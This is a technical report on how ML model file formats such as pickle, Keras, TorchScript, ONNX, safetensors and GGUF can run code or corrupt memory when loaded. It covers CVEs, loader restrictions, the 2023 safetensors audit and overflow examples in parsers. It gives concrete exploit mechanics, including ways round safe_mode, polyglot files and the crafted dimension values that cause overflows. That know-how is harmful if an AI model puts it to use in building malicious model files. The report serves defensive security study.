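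## What different model formats allow a file to execute

Model formats differ in how much a file can control the program that loads it. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) describes formats ranging from those that store only weights to those that store whole objects, which may include executable ones. Many formats fall in between, storing the model's computation along with its weights. A description of a computation is a kind of program, so the risk depends on which operations it can use.

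The table places ten formats on a scale of five steps. It assumes a loader with current default settings and no bugs.

| What the file can do | Format | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hold numbers only | safetensors | The header has only names, types, shapes, positions and text |
| | MessagePack | This general data format, which Google's library Flax uses, has no function calls |
| | NumPy files | They hold raw arrays, and the loader refuses pickled objects by default |
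| Hold numbers and a template that an application interprets later | GGUF | The metadata can include a chat template |
| Describe a computation from a fixed set of operations | ONNX | The file can only name operations that the reader already has |
| Describe a computation that can touch files or call custom code | TensorFlow SavedModel | TensorFlow's operations include reading and writing files |
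| | TorchScript | The file contains source code that can call file operations |
| | Keras files | The file names the Python classes that the loader should build |
| Run any program | joblib | It extends pickle to handle large arrays |
| | pickle | It can call any function that Python can import |

GGUF ranks above safetensors only because its template is in the same file as the weights.

### Formats that describe a computation

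An ONNX file holds a graph, which lists the model's operations and shows where each result goes next. A simple layer might be a multiplication by a table of weights followed by an addition. The file only names the operations, and the program that runs the model supplies their code. In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) compared how popular frameworks save models and concluded that ONNX's limited set of operations makes arbitrary code execution unlikely. The standard operations include loops, so a malicious file could keep a processor busy, but no standard operation opens a network connection or writes a file. Developers can add operations through external libraries, and an ONNX file can then call that custom code, but only if the user has already installed it.

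SavedModel, the native format of Google's TensorFlow framework, also stores a graph. *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs* (2026) calls SavedModel inherently more secure than pickle because it does not directly execute arbitrary Python code. But Digregorio and colleagues classify it as allowing arbitrary code execution by design, and report that TensorFlow's developers describe loading untrusted models as insecure.

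An attacker can do damage without Python. Digregorio and colleagues cite TensorAbuse, an attack that uses legitimate TensorFlow functions to access files and send network messages while a model runs. A model that can write files could replace a script that the computer will run later. Kellas and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had observed a real attack through SavedModel or ONNX.

TorchScript is PyTorch's format for models that have to run without Python, for example inside a C++ program. According to Palo Alto Networks' *PAIT TCHST 301*, a TorchScript archive contains Python source files as well as pickles. PyTorch compiles the source itself and supports only part of the Python language, so the code cannot import arbitrary modules, but it can call PyTorch's built-in operators. Conference Intel's *Unveiling the Hidden Perils of the TorchScript Engine in PyTorch*, a summary of a 2025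 talk at the Black Hat security conference, reports more than 2,000 of these operators, including one that writes files and one that reads them. PyTorch's security policy, *SECURITY.md*, states that "models are programs" and that running an untrusted model is equivalent to running untrusted code.

### When JSON works as code

Keras, a library for building neural networks, saves a model as a ZIP archive whose main entry is JSON text describing the layers. When Keras loads the model, it creates the Python objects specified in that text. Safetensors headers are also JSON, but a safetensors reader turns them into a list of tensors.

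A Keras model may include a Lambda layer, which wraps a piece of the author's own Python code. The saved file contains this code in compiled form. Keras 2.13 introduced a setting called "safe_mode", on by default, that makes the loader refuse such layers. With the setting off, a Keras file can run any program. Digregorio and colleagues found three ways to run code with it on:

- **Naming a function as a layer.** Keras checked only that the name led to a function. The researchers named one that runs operating-system commands, and Keras called it while loading the model. Version 3.9 limited imports to trusted modules, mostly Keras's own.
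- **Using Keras against itself.** The trusted modules included a function that turns safe mode off. A file could call it through a Lambda layer and then have Keras load a second model without protection.
- **Using the old format.** Keras still opens older models in HDF5, a general container for scientific data. The loader accepted the safe_mode setting for these files but silently ignored it until version 3.11.3.

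Google's security team told the researchers that it would no longer treat safe_mode as a security boundary, and wrote that "models are code", but the Keras developers fixed the HDF5 problem.

Digregorio and colleagues found a similar weakness in skops, a JSON-based format for traditional machine learning models built with scikit-learn. Skops requires users to approve unfamiliar types before loading a file. For one kind of entry, it checked the module and function names together but ignored the module name when loading the function. An attacker could therefore show the user a harmless name and call something else.

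The word "safe" also influences users. Digregorio and colleagues showed Keras loading scripts to 53 people who had loaded or shared models before. When safe_mode was off, 44 worried about arbitrary code execution, but only 8 did when it was on. The sample is small, but the drop is large, and the researchers had bypassed safe_mode three times.

### Why lists of safe formats disagree

Hugging Face marks HDF5, SavedModel, ONNX and NumPy as safe in its safetensors documentation, meaning that somebody can use a randomly downloaded file and "expect not to run arbitrary code". The page's author describes the comparison as "very personal and probably biased". Casey and colleagues, in their 2025 study of safetensors, instead list ONNX, NumPy and HDF5 among the formats that let an attacker insert code that runs during loading. They cite a 2011 paper about pickle, published six years before ONNX existed.

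The evidence about ONNX comes from an earlier experiment, *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli, 2024). The researchers saved Python code as text in each model's metadata, reloaded the file, extracted the text and passed it to Python's function for running code. They counted 1,901 of 1,919 ONNX files as exploited, along with five TorchScript files tested in much the same way.

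This experiment does not show that loading an ONNX file runs code. Casey and colleagues acknowledge that the victim would have to execute the text, and suggest that an attacker could claim the model needs this step to work. The same trick would work with safetensors metadata or a plain text file. ONNX passes the test that Casey and colleagues set in 2025, which is whether code runs during loading.

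Whether an HDF5 file can execute code depends on what it contains. The format stores arrays and descriptions, and Keras can use it for weights alone. Keras's older files for complete models also store the layer descriptions in it, including any Lambda code. Hugging Face rates HDF5 as TensorFlow uses it, so its "safe" mark is too generous for complete models. Casey and colleagues are right about complete models, although they could not test the attack because they had trouble loading the TensorFlow models. Hugging Face is also concerned that the HDF5 library has about 210,000 lines of code and a history of memory errors.

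The disagreement over NumPy depends on one loader option. A NumPy array can hold Python objects instead of numbers, and NumPy saves such an array as a pickle inside its own file. Since 2019, the loading function has refused these files unless the programmer sets "allow_pickle" to true. Hugging Face's "safe" rating is therefore correct for the default setting, and the "unsafe" rating in Casey and colleagues' 2024 study is correct when the option is on. The study did not test an attack on NumPy.

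The share of model files counted as unsafe depends on how formats are classified. Casey and colleagues reported in 2024 that 59 percent of the 22,834 model files they examined on the Hugging Face Hub used unsafe formats. The figure falls to 40 percent if NumPy and ONNX files count as safe.

### Restricting what a pickle may call

Developers can also keep pickle and limit the functions that a file may call. This is the main alternative to replacing the format because it lets people keep using their existing files. PyTorch added such a restriction, the `weights_only` option, in version 1.13 in late 2022. The message accompanying the change, *Add `weights_only` option to `torch.load`*, lists what a file could then contain: tensors and their storage, plus basic Python types such as numbers, text, lists and dictionaries.

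The option replaces Python's pickle machine with PyTorch's own version, which cannot import anything while it loads a file. When a pickle names a function or class, the machine checks the name against a fixed list of those needed to rebuild ordinary tensors and a few other types. PyTorch's *weights only unpickler*, the machine's source file, includes an ordered dictionary and a counter among the permitted classes. The earlier demonstration, which passed a command to the operating system, would fail at its GLOBAL instruction because the function named there is not on the list.

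At first, programmers had to turn the option on. It became the default in version 2.6, which Kellas and colleagues date to November 2024, although the final release came out in January 2025. In *BC-Breaking Change*, a notice to developers, mikaylagawarecki explained that existing files containing named collections of plain tensors would still load. Files containing a complete model object would fail to load, and NumPy arrays and customized tensor types would need the user's permission.

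When a file fails to load, the error message suggests turning the restriction off or adding the missing function to the list. PyTorch advises doing either only if the file comes from a trusted source. A helper function shows which names a file needs without running it, but it can miss types that the pickle creates during loading. PyTorch's protection is thus strongest for ordinary files, while for unusual ones the user must decide whether a function is dangerous. The restriction also does not prevent denial of service, such as a file that exhausts the computer's memory.

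In April 2025, OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) recorded a flaw in PyTorch that let a file run commands even with the weights_only option on. The flaw is rated 9.3 out of 10 for severity and affects version 2.5.1 and earlier. PyTorch fixed it in 2.6.0, the same release that made the option the default. The flaw therefore added risk only for people who had turned the option on for protection, because everyone else was already open to ordinary pickle attacks. Ji'an Zhou, who found the flaw, noted in the advisory reproduced in Docker Scout's *CVE-2025-32434* that PyTorch's documentation had treated the option as safe.

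The 2025 Black Hat talk by Zhou and a colleague from Alibaba Cloud very probably describes the same flaw. According to Conference Intel, PyTorch handled TorchScript files through a separate path, so the restrictions on pickle did not apply. An attacker could supply a TorchScript file instead of an ordinary one and use TorchScript's file operators. The researchers ran code this way through Hugging Face's Transformers library and vLLM, a program for serving language models. Both projects have since fixed the problem, but some other software still required an old version of PyTorch.

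OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026) describes a later flaw in the restricted pickle machine itself, which did not properly check pickle instructions or the descriptions of stored data. A malicious file could, for example, use SETITEM, an instruction that normally stores a dictionary entry, to corrupt memory and potentially run code without calling a forbidden function. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026) lists version 2.10.0 as the first with a fix. A safetensors reader can also have memory errors, but its developers do not have to make a set of pickle instructions safe in every possible order.

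### How many real models a restricted loader accepts

Kellas and colleagues measured how often the default list in weights_only is too short. They took the 1,500 most popular Hugging Face repositories that had models only in pickle form, and successfully examined 1,426. A tool listed the functions and classes in each file without running it. In 219 repositories, or 15.4 percent, at least one model needed something that weights_only forbids. These models used only 36 different forbidden names, many from major libraries such as NumPy and Transformers.

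Some libraries deal with this by turning the protection off. Flair, a text analysis library, does so because its models need functions that aren't on PyTorch's list. As a result, weights_only may not protect someone who loads a Flair model in the recommended way, even with a recent version of PyTorch.

Kellas and colleagues' own system, PickleBall, makes two lists for each type of model, one of the names that a pickle may import and a shorter one of the functions that it may call. It first searches the library's source code for the class that defines the model. If the class has a `__reduce__` method, PickleBall permits the function that the method returns. Otherwise, it permits the class itself and then examines its subclasses and the types of its attributes. It repeats this for every new type it finds.

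PickleBall then replaces the normal pickle loader. If a file refers to a name that is not on the list, PickleBall substitutes a harmless placeholder and raises an error only if something tries to use it. This lets a model load despite gaps in the analysis, since the missing names may belong to leftover training information that is not needed to run it.

The researchers tested both approaches on 252 benign models from 16 libraries and 84 malicious ones. Of the malicious models, 82 came from earlier searches of Hugging Face's hub, and the researchers built the other two to evade scanners. Both loaders blocked all 84. They differed in how many benign models they could load:

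| Library | Benign models | Loaded by weights_only | Loaded by PickleBall |
|---|---|---|---|
| flair | 18 | 0 | 17 |
| PyAnnote | 14 | 0 | 10 |
| YOLOv5 | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| YOLOv11 | 51 | 0 | 15 |
| MeloTTS | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Eleven others | 149 | 149 | 149 |
| Total | 252 | 157 (62.3%) | 201 (79.8%) |

The totals depend heavily on the choice of libraries. For each library, weights_only loaded either every model or none, and more than half of the failures came from YOLOv11, an image-recognition library. The earlier figure of 15.4 percent is a better guide to popular pickle repositories, although it comes from inspecting the files rather than loading them.

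PickleBall's own failures often had mundane causes. Many YOLO models refer to a class by a shorter name than the one in the library, so the name in the file does not match the list. The two MeloTTS models loaded correctly but then opened another pickle while running, and PickleBall blocked a function in it. The researchers also had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries by hand before their analysis tool could process it. PickleBall took a median of 14 seconds to make a list, and using the list adds a median of 1.75 percent to the loading time.

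Scanners look for known dangerous functions, so they can miss attacks that use other functions. ModelScan, a scanner that Hugging Face's hub uses, missed 9 of the 84 malicious models. Some called functions that were not on its list, and others loaded a second payload through functions such as NumPy's loader. A restricted loader blocks unfamiliar functions by default, so its mistakes usually stop a safe model from loading rather than let an attack through.

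Both loaders blocked all 84 malicious models, but an attacker who designs a file around a loader's list might still get past it. PickleBall's lists are much longer than most models need. For example, models from sentence_transformers, a library for comparing texts, imported five names and called two functions, while PickleBall permitted 1,087 names and 61 functions. Kellas and colleagues knew of no attack that combines permitted functions to cause harm, but they do not rule one out.

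## What the 2023 audit of safetensors found

The safetensors specification doesn't provide for instructions in a file, but a program that reads the file can still have bugs. The main evidence about Hugging Face's own reader is a review by the security firm Trail of Bits in March 2023. Hugging Face commissioned it with the research group EleutherAI and Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, because they wanted an outside check before making safetensors the default format for saved models.

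### How the auditors worked

Two consultants worked from March 20 to 24, a total of two person-weeks, according to Dahlgren and colleagues. They examined one snapshot of the reference library, including the layer that lets Python programs use its Rust code. The audit was short, but the library was small, at about 400 lines according to Hugging Face's documentation from before the audit.

The consultants asked whether a malicious file could run code or crash a program, and whether the library checked its input and had tests for hostile files. They also asked whether the specification was clear enough to prevent polyglots (files that are valid in more than one format) and to keep different parsers from interpreting the same file differently.

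The auditors read the code by hand, looking mainly for missing checks and memory errors, and ran tools that search source code for common mistakes. One tool counted uses of "unsafe" Rust, code that turns off some of the language's memory protections. Others checked for dependencies with known vulnerabilities and for calls that crash a program instead of returning an error.

The consultants also wrote property tests, which used randomly generated inputs to check that saving tensors and loading them again returns the same tensors. One test did this for 100 random sets of tensors. Because the tests started from valid tensors, they could reveal that the library corrupted valid data, but not that it accepted invalid files. The consultants also had to assume rules that were missing from the specification, for example that no dimension is zero.

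The library already had fuzzers for its loading code, and the consultants added fuzzing to their Python tests. They don't report how long this added fuzzing ran or its results, so the audit is fairly weak evidence about how the library handles large numbers of malformed files.

### The ten findings

The consultants reported ten problems. They rated three as medium severity, three as low and three as informational, and left the severity of one undetermined. Hugging Face then made changes, which Trail of Bits reviewed on April 26.

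| Finding | Severity | What Hugging Face did |
|---|---|---|
| The reader did not compare the tensors' positions with the size of the file | Medium | Made the reader reject a mismatch |
| Size calculations could overflow | Medium | Added overflow checks |
| Few tests used malformed input | Medium | Added tests and input checks |
| The library did not check requests for part of a tensor against its shape | Low | Added the check |
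| Unclear JSON rules could make parsers disagree | Low | Improved the documentation |
| Most Python dependencies had no version limits | Low | Set limits |
| The reader accepted zero-sized tensors | Informational | Banned them, then reversed the ban |
| Saving could crash if the metadata did not convert to JSON | Informational | Returned an error instead |
| The reader accepted infinities and "not a number" values | Informational | Documented this |
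| A conversion script loaded pickle files without restrictions | Undetermined | Added a warning and a confirmation step |

One of the medium-severity findings is a shortage of tests. The existing tests ran more than 87 percent of the library's lines, but mostly with well-formed files, and many of the lines that reject bad files had never run in a test.

### Files that are valid in two formats

The safetensors parser checked that the tensors followed one another without gaps, but not that the last one ended where the file did, so an attacker could append anything to the file. Keras's native format is a ZIP archive, which can follow other data, so an attacker could append a backdoored Keras model to a harmless safetensors model. A scanner that read the combined file as safetensors would load only the harmless model and miss the backdoor, while a user whose software read it as Keras would load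 the backdoored model.

The consultants built working polyglots with Keras, PDF, ZIP and TFRecords, a TensorFlow data format. The PDF of their audit report is also a valid ZIP archive containing the four examples.

The missing check also let through files with too little data. An attacker could list tensors in the header but omit all their data, and the program would crash when it first tried to use a tensor.

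Hugging Face's fix handles both cases with one comparison, which is still in version 0.7.0 of *tensor.rs*. The combined size of the length field, header and tensors must equal the file size. Dahlgren and colleagues also warned that raising the limit on header length would make more polyglots possible.

### Why the overflow caused a crash

The audited version did not check for overflow when it calculated a tensor's size. A Rust program built for testing stops if a multiplication overflows, but one built for release normally uses the wrapped result, so a false shape could pass if the wrapped size matched the offsets.

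The old reader would have accepted the earlier example, a list of 2⁶² + 6 F32 numbers whose calculated size wraps round to 24 bytes. Suppose a program then tries to read the thousandth number, which should occupy bytes 3,996 to 3,999. Rust stores the length of a block of data with its address and checks the request against that length. Since the block has only 24 bytes, the program stops with an error called a panic. The attacker cannot use the false shape to read or overwrite neighboring memory, but can crash the program, which is a real problem for a server that loads other people's models.

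C and C++ programs often keep only the address, so nothing stops them from going past the end. *Integer Overflow in safetensors-cpp Enables Heap Buffer Overflow via Malicious Model Files*, a bug report from early 2026, demonstrates this with an independent C++ reader. The reporter made a 128-byte file containing one F32 tensor with these dimensions:

4,194,305 × 4,194,305 × 211,106,198,978,564

The true product of the dimensions is about 3.7 × 10²⁷, but in 64-bit arithmetic it wraps to exactly 4. Four F32 numbers take 16 bytes, which matches the size of the file's data, so the file passes the reader's validation. The reporter's test program then reserved 16 bytes and began writing a number for each of the 4,194,305 positions in the first dimension. The fifth number landed just past the reserved memory, which is a heap overflow. Hugging Face's library rejects the same file with an overflow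 error.

The bad write happened in the test program, not in safetensors-cpp. A real application would have the same problem if it allocated memory for the wrapped total but looped over the stated dimensions. The reporter considers this normal for machine-learning software but names no application that does it. The danger is still plausible because Databricks' *ggml gguf file format vulnerabilities* documents heap overflows from the same kind of arithmetic in GGUF's C reader.

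Another of the audit's findings shows a limitation of Rust's bounds checks. A program can ask safetensors for part of a tensor, and the library did not check such requests against the tensor's shape. In a table with two rows and three columns, stored row by row, a request for the first four columns of the second row runs past the end of the data, and Rust stops the program. The same request for the first row returns the three correct numbers and then the first number of the second row. Rust's bounds checks don't catch this because that number is inside the tensor, so the program gets wrong data without any error. To exploit this, an attacker would need some influence over the request, which comes from the application and not from the file.

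### Disagreements between parsers

Before the audit, the specification consisted of a few lines about the header length, the JSON header and the bytes after it, and didn't mention duplicate names. Dahlgren and colleagues listed four questions it left open: which kinds of JSON a header may use, whether a tensor can be empty, whether values can be infinite or "not a number", and whether every byte of data must belong to a tensor.

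Hugging Face has since settled the last three, but apart from explicitly banning duplicate names, it still leaves the JSON question to the reference library's parser. The auditors had criticized a similar arrangement because if the parser's developers changed how it handled duplicates, the meaning of a safetensors file would change too.

This concern had a precedent. Versions of UltraJSON, the preferred parser in the independent reader pysafetensors, have handled Unicode escapes (codes that stand for characters) inconsistently, so two people using the same safetensors reader with different versions of UltraJSON might see different tensor names. JSON parsers have also read large numbers differently. The safetensors-cpp report therefore kept every dimension below 2⁵³ so that a parser that stores numbers as floating point would not round it.

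Trail of Bits considered this finding resolved once Hugging Face improved the documentation. The new documentation gives developers of other readers a rule to follow but does not change readers that already accept duplicates.

### The conversion script

The safetensors repository included a script that converted PyTorch files to safetensors. It loaded the original file with PyTorch's weights_only restriction off, so a malicious pickle could run code on the machine doing the conversion. The script's documentation described the converted file as safe but did not warn of this risk.

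The consultants could not rate this finding because they did not know whether Hugging Face ran the script on its own servers, or with what protection. They suggested adding a warning in the short term and either turning the restriction on or deleting the script in the long term. Hugging Face added the warning and asked users to confirm. The concern was justified, as *Malice in Chains* (Janus, 2024) presented a way to hijack safetensors conversion on Hugging Face.

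### Ratings and fixes

Trail of Bits also graded the library's code by category. It rated memory safety and error handling "strong", the highest grade, because the core library had no unsafe code and the Python layer had only a little, for memory mapping. It rated the handling of complexity "satisfactory", and maintenance and testing "moderate". Arithmetic, data handling and documentation were "weak", which it defines as having many issues that affect safety.

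These ratings are consistent because the code often failed to check the data it read from files, but Rust limited the resulting damage. The same logic written in C could have had the same missing checks and much worse consequences.

Trail of Bits counted nine of the ten findings as resolved. The exception concerned zero-sized tensors. Hugging Face banned them, then found that PyTorch and other libraries produce them, and lifted the ban so that people could keep loading models that contain them.

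"Resolved" is used broadly here. Hugging Face changed the code so that the polyglots, the overflow and the unchecked requests could no longer occur in the way the consultants described. It addressed parser disagreements and unusual values only in the documentation. The conversion script could still run a malicious pickle if the user ignored the warning.

Trail of Bits' review of the fixes applies only to the code as it was in April 2023, and Hugging Face has since disabled at least one check. Source code from soon after the audit, stored on docs.rs, rejects a header that does not begin with an opening brace. Hugging Face had disabled that check by version 0.7.0, though the loss is small.

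### What happened to the long-term advice

Hugging Face has not adopted the auditors' main proposals for the format. The header is still JSON, and the file still has no signature or version number. EleutherAI and its partners said in 2023 that they planned to release version 1.0 of the library soon. In September 2026, the newest version listed in CERN's package index is a test release of 0.9.0.

Compatibility is probably why safetensors still lacks the file signature the auditors proposed. Existing readers treat the first eight bytes as the header length, so they would interpret a signature of ordinary letters there as an enormous number and reject the file. Many more people use the format now than when the auditors proposed the change, so making it would be much more disruptive.

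The auditors argued for replacing JSON with a simple binary header because developers could describe it in a language such as Kaitai Struct, then automatically generate parsers for different programming languages from that one description. This would resolve the problems with duplicate names and odd text, but it would not by itself have prevented the overflow in safetensors-cpp, which parsed the dimensions correctly and then multiplied them without a check.

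Dahlgren and colleagues also recommended that Hugging Face publish test files so that developers could check that their readers accepted the same files as valid. This more modest recommendation might have helped more. An obvious test file would be one with an overflowing shape, and safetensors-cpp would have failed that test.

### The sponsors' announcement

The sponsors published the full audit report, along with EleutherAI's summary, *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*. They reported that the auditors had found no critical flaw leading to arbitrary code execution, and that Hugging Face had fixed the polyglot problem, clarified some imprecise parts of the specification, and improved the tests.

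In its summary, Trail of Bits refers to "significant flaws that could impact system confidentiality, integrity, or availability". It also notes that such reviews have a fixed time limit and warns against treating the findings as a complete list.

The sponsors' statement is accurate about loading a safetensors file, since none of the findings would let such a file run code through the library. But their list leaves out the overflow and the conversion script, although the audit report's title for the script finding includes the words "vulnerable to arbitrary code execution". Someone who read only the announcement would not learn that converting old models to safetensors carried a risk of running malicious code, which the format was meant to prevent.

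EleutherAI and its partners wrote that it is "impossible to prove the absence of flaws" and fairly called the audit a major step in giving reassurance. If "safe" in the title means that the library has no exploitable bugs, two person-weeks of work cannot support it. Making safetensors the default did not require that level of assurance, because the alternative was pickle.

### Later reports about the official library

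People have kept finding small problems in Hugging Face's library. Gachara (2026), in *safetensors-poc*, showed that one function still multiplied dimensions without checking for overflow, three years after the auditors advised replacing all such arithmetic on untrusted values. The function creates a tensor view, an object that pairs a shape with some bytes. Given a shape of 2³² by 2³² and no data, it calculates a size of zero and accepts the combination. When a program tries to use the view, Rust panics.

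Gachara rates the bug 7.5 out of 10, which seems too high. The reader in version 0.7.0 does not call this function when it loads a file. It validates the header with checked arithmetic and then creates the views directly. An attacker would need an application that takes a shape from somewhere else and passes it to the function, and even then could only crash the program.

Another report from May 2026, *SafeTensors F002 Zero-Size Offset Bypass*, concerns zero-sized tensors, which Hugging Face had decided to keep allowing. A zero-sized tensor can start at the same position as one that contains data. The reporter treats this as a way around the ban on overlaps, but an empty tensor has no bytes to share, and the same tests confirm that the library still rejects overlaps between tensors that contain data.

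A header within the 100-megabyte size limit can also be slow to process. *Vulnerability Report*, posted on Hugging Face's hub in 2026, describes files with 100,000 or more tensor entries that use up processor time and memory. An entry for an empty tensor takes about 60 bytes, so a header can hold more than 1.5 million of them. Such a file could delay a server that loads models on request. The limit still caps the processing time and memory used, and an attacker has to supply a 100-megabyte header to reach that cap.

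The security company Snyk lists no direct vulnerabilities in Hugging Face's Python package, on a page whose newest entries are test releases from April 2026. This is mildly reassuring for such a widely used library, but vulnerability databases include only bugs that someone has found and reported.

No later public audit of safetensors seems to exist. Trail of Bits' catalog entry for its safetensors review also lists newer AI projects, including two audits from September 2026, but no second review of safetensors.

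A more recent audit of another model format suggests what a longer search can find. In *PyTorch ExecuTorch Audit Complete!*, Woeste describes Trail of Bits' January and February 2026 review of ExecuTorch, which runs PyTorch models on phones and other small devices. The auditors fuzzed the code that reads its model files. OSTIF, the open-source fund that organized the work, counts 42 findings with a security impact, eight of them high severity. Most were failures to validate data, as in safetensors. ExecuTorch is a much larger project, so the totals are not directly comparable.

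Repeating and extending the 2023 audit would also cost much less today, because finding bugs has become cheaper. In *rust-in-peace*, Sergei G (2026) used AI agents to search open-source Rust projects and confirmed 63 bugs by reproducing each one. They included panics on untrusted input and truncated integers that reached unsafe code, where Rust's usual protection no longer applies. Sergei G does not mention safetensors, but estimates that a fuzzing setup that would have taken real engineering time two years earlier now takes an evening and a few dollars.

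### Bugs in independent readers

Programs that read safetensors files without Hugging Face's library get none of its fixes. The developer of safetensors-cpp added a separate reader in C in December 2025, and *safetensors-cpp (syoyo) heap-buffer-overflow READ in csafetensors_get_tensor_data PoC* describes a flaw in it. The report's 75-byte test file lists a tensor of one million F32 numbers, which needs four million bytes, but contains only four bytes of tensor data. The C reader loads the file and returns the data's address without its length. An application that relies on the listed shape to decide how much to read then reads far past the end of the data.

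The C reader has a validation function that catches this file, but the loading functions never call it, so every application has to call it itself. The project's fuzzer missed the problem because it tests only the older C++ code. The reporter says the flaw allows reading but not writing and would not run an attacker's code by itself, and could not identify any affected application.

Failures in other readers range from nuisances to serious bugs:

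- IBM's fast loader, fastsafetensors, crashes if a header contains an unknown number type, according to *fastsafetensors header DoS*. The model-serving programs vLLM and SGLang can use this loader, but only if the operator selects it. A crash while a server is starting is mostly a nuisance, because the operator can simply choose another file.
- Crucible, a project that looks for bugs in AI software, found three vulnerabilities in how stable-diffusion.cpp, a C++ image generator, loads models. The maintainers fixed all three in a change titled "harden safetensors and gguf loading code".
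- Apple's machine-learning library MLX has its own safetensors loader. Crucible's *Specialized Harnesses* includes a fuzzing program for it, but Crucible's list of fixed bugs has no entry for MLX. That could mean that the fuzzer found nothing or that any bugs are still unfixed, since the list omits those.

### Code execution through metadata

An application can also reintroduce code execution after a safetensors reader has parsed a file correctly. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found an example in FlexTok, an image-processing library from Apple and the Swiss university EPFL. FlexTok could store a model's configuration as text in the safetensors `__metadata__` entry. When loading a model, it used a function that cannot run code to convert this text into a Python dictionary.

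FlexTok then passed the dictionary to Hydra, a configuration tool that creates Python objects. Hydra takes the name of any class or function and calls it with the arguments supplied. An attacker could name Python's function for running code and supply a program as its argument. This is essentially what pickle's GLOBAL and REDUCE instructions do, except that the name and the argument come from a valid safetensors file.

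Palo Alto Networks reported the problem in April 2025, and FlexTok's developers fixed it in June by limiting which classes a file can name. By December 2025, Unit 42 had found no malicious models that exploited it. Hugging Face's hub did not flag safetensors files as potentially unsafe or make their metadata easy for users to inspect, so someone checking a model before loading it could easily have missed an attack.

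## Memory errors and fuzzing results in GGUF parsers

llama.cpp's GGUF parser is written in C and C++, which lack Rust's bounds checks. Since January 2024, researchers have repeatedly found that a malformed GGUF file could make the parser read or write outside its allocated memory. By contrast, an integer overflow in Hugging Face's safetensors reader, which is written in Rust, could only crash the program.

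### How a data file can take over a program

The tensors and settings in a GGUF file are not instructions, so an attacker who exploits a memory error has to change what the parser itself does. The parser may hold data from the file in a block of memory on the heap, the area where a program keeps much of its working data. A nearby block may contain the address of a function the program will call later. If the parser writes past the end of the first block, bytes from the file can replace that address. When the program next calls the function, it jumps to an address the attacker chose.

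Most overflows are hard to turn into code execution. Operating systems load programs at random addresses and block code from running in memory meant for data, so the attacker usually has to find out where things are in memory and assemble the attack from code already in the program. The resulting exploit may work against only one version of the software. A malicious pickle, by contrast, needs no bug to run code. Developers can also fix a memory error without changing the file format.

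### The overflows of 2024

On January 23, 2024, five months after GGUF's release, Neil Archibald of Databricks reported several flaws to GGML's developers. The first was in how the reader allocated memory for metadata. The reader multiplied the number of metadata entries given in the file by 48, the size in bytes of its record for one entry, to get the amount to allocate. It then filled in records one at a time until it reached the number given in the file.

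Archibald's test file gave the number of entries as 55555555555555a in hexadecimal, or about 384 quadrillion:

384,307,168,202,282,330 × 48 = 2⁶⁴ + 224

A 64-bit calculation drops the 2⁶⁴, so the reader allocated only 224 bytes, enough for four records. The loop still used the original count and kept writing until the test file ran out, after 1,280 entries, which take 61,440 bytes. The program then detected the heap corruption and aborted.

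Four more calculations had the same weakness:

| Number taken from the file | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Tensors | Multiplied by 88 bytes, the size of one description |
| Length of a string | Increased by one byte, for an end marker |
| Elements in an array | Multiplied by the size of one element |
| Strings in an array | Multiplied by 16 bytes |

Adding one byte to a length of 2⁶⁴ − 1 overflows it to zero. A sixth flaw was that the reader looked up the size of an array's elements by using a type code from the file as a table index, without checking that the index was in range. An invalid code could therefore make it read an unrelated number as the size.

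Databricks found "almost no bounds checking" in the reader, which also rarely checked whether its memory allocations had succeeded. The developers merged fixes for all six flaws on January 29. On the same day, the security group Cisco Talos contacted them about the overflow in string arrays, which it had found independently. Cisco Talos' *CVE-2024-21825*, named after the flaw's number in the public list of disclosed vulnerabilities, rates the flaw's severity at 8.8 out of 10. Another report, Cisco Talos' *Talos Vulnerability Report*, covers the tensor count. Two teams found the same mistakes within days of each other, which suggests that the mistakes were easy to find.

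Both teams warned that an attacker could use the flaws to run code, and Databricks called some of them "fairly easy to exploit", but the teams' published demonstrations show only crashes.

### Overflows that came back

The next overflow in this code involved addition. To check that the tensors follow one another, the reader keeps a running total of their padded sizes and compares each tensor's offset with it. An advisory from llama.cpp for CVE-2025-53630, published in July 2025, shows how two tensors could get past this check:

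- The first tensor has a size of 13 × 2⁶⁰ bytes and starts at zero.
- The second has a size of 3 × 2⁶⁰ + 1,024 bytes and starts at 13 × 2⁶⁰, exactly where the running total puts it.

Both offsets are correct, so the reader accepts them. Adding the second tensor's size brings the total to 2⁶⁴ + 1,024, which wraps round to 1,024. The reader then allocates 1,024 bytes for the whole data section but still places the second tensor 13 × 2⁶⁰ bytes from the start of that section. The demonstration program crashed when it tried to print that tensor's first numbers.

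The developers' fix for this was incomplete. According to *CVE-2026-27940 Detail* in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), another overflow in the same function bypassed it because "the fix overlooked some areas". This time, the reader wrote at least 528 bytes from the file past the end of a block of memory. An attacker can choose those bytes, which makes this overflow more useful to them than a crash on a bad address. llama.cpp build b8146 was the first with the new fix.

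A further advisory, llama.cpp's *Heap Buffer Overflow via Integer Overflow in GGUF Tensor Parsing* (2026), concerns the size of a single tensor. Its example is a tensor of four-byte numbers with dimensions 1,024 × 1,024 × (2⁴² + 1). llama.cpp calculates the distance from the first number to the last and adds the size of one number:

4 + (1,023 × 4) + (1,023 × 4,096) + (2⁴² × 2²²) = 4,194,304 + 2⁶⁴

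llama.cpp's GGUF reader checked that the number of elements, 2⁶² + 2²⁰, fit in a signed 64-bit integer, but it did not check the number of bytes, which is four times larger. The byte count overflows 64 bits and wraps round to about 4 megabytes. llama.cpp's developers published an advisory on the bug in March 2026 and list b7824 as the build with the fix.

Each of these fixes dealt with the calculation in a particular report, and somebody then found another unprotected calculation. The March advisory recommends the more general remedy of using arithmetic that reports an overflow instead of wrapping. Trail of Bits gave Hugging Face the same advice in 2023.

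Some unsafe values in a GGUF file cause memory errors only after the parser has finished reading the header. In June 2025, llama.cpp (2025) disclosed an overflow in the code that loads a model's vocabulary. Before copying a token's text, the program converted the text's length to a signed 32-bit number and checked whether the text would fit. A length of three billion becomes about minus 1.3 billion when converted this way. Because a negative length is smaller than any available space, the check passed and the program copied the full text.

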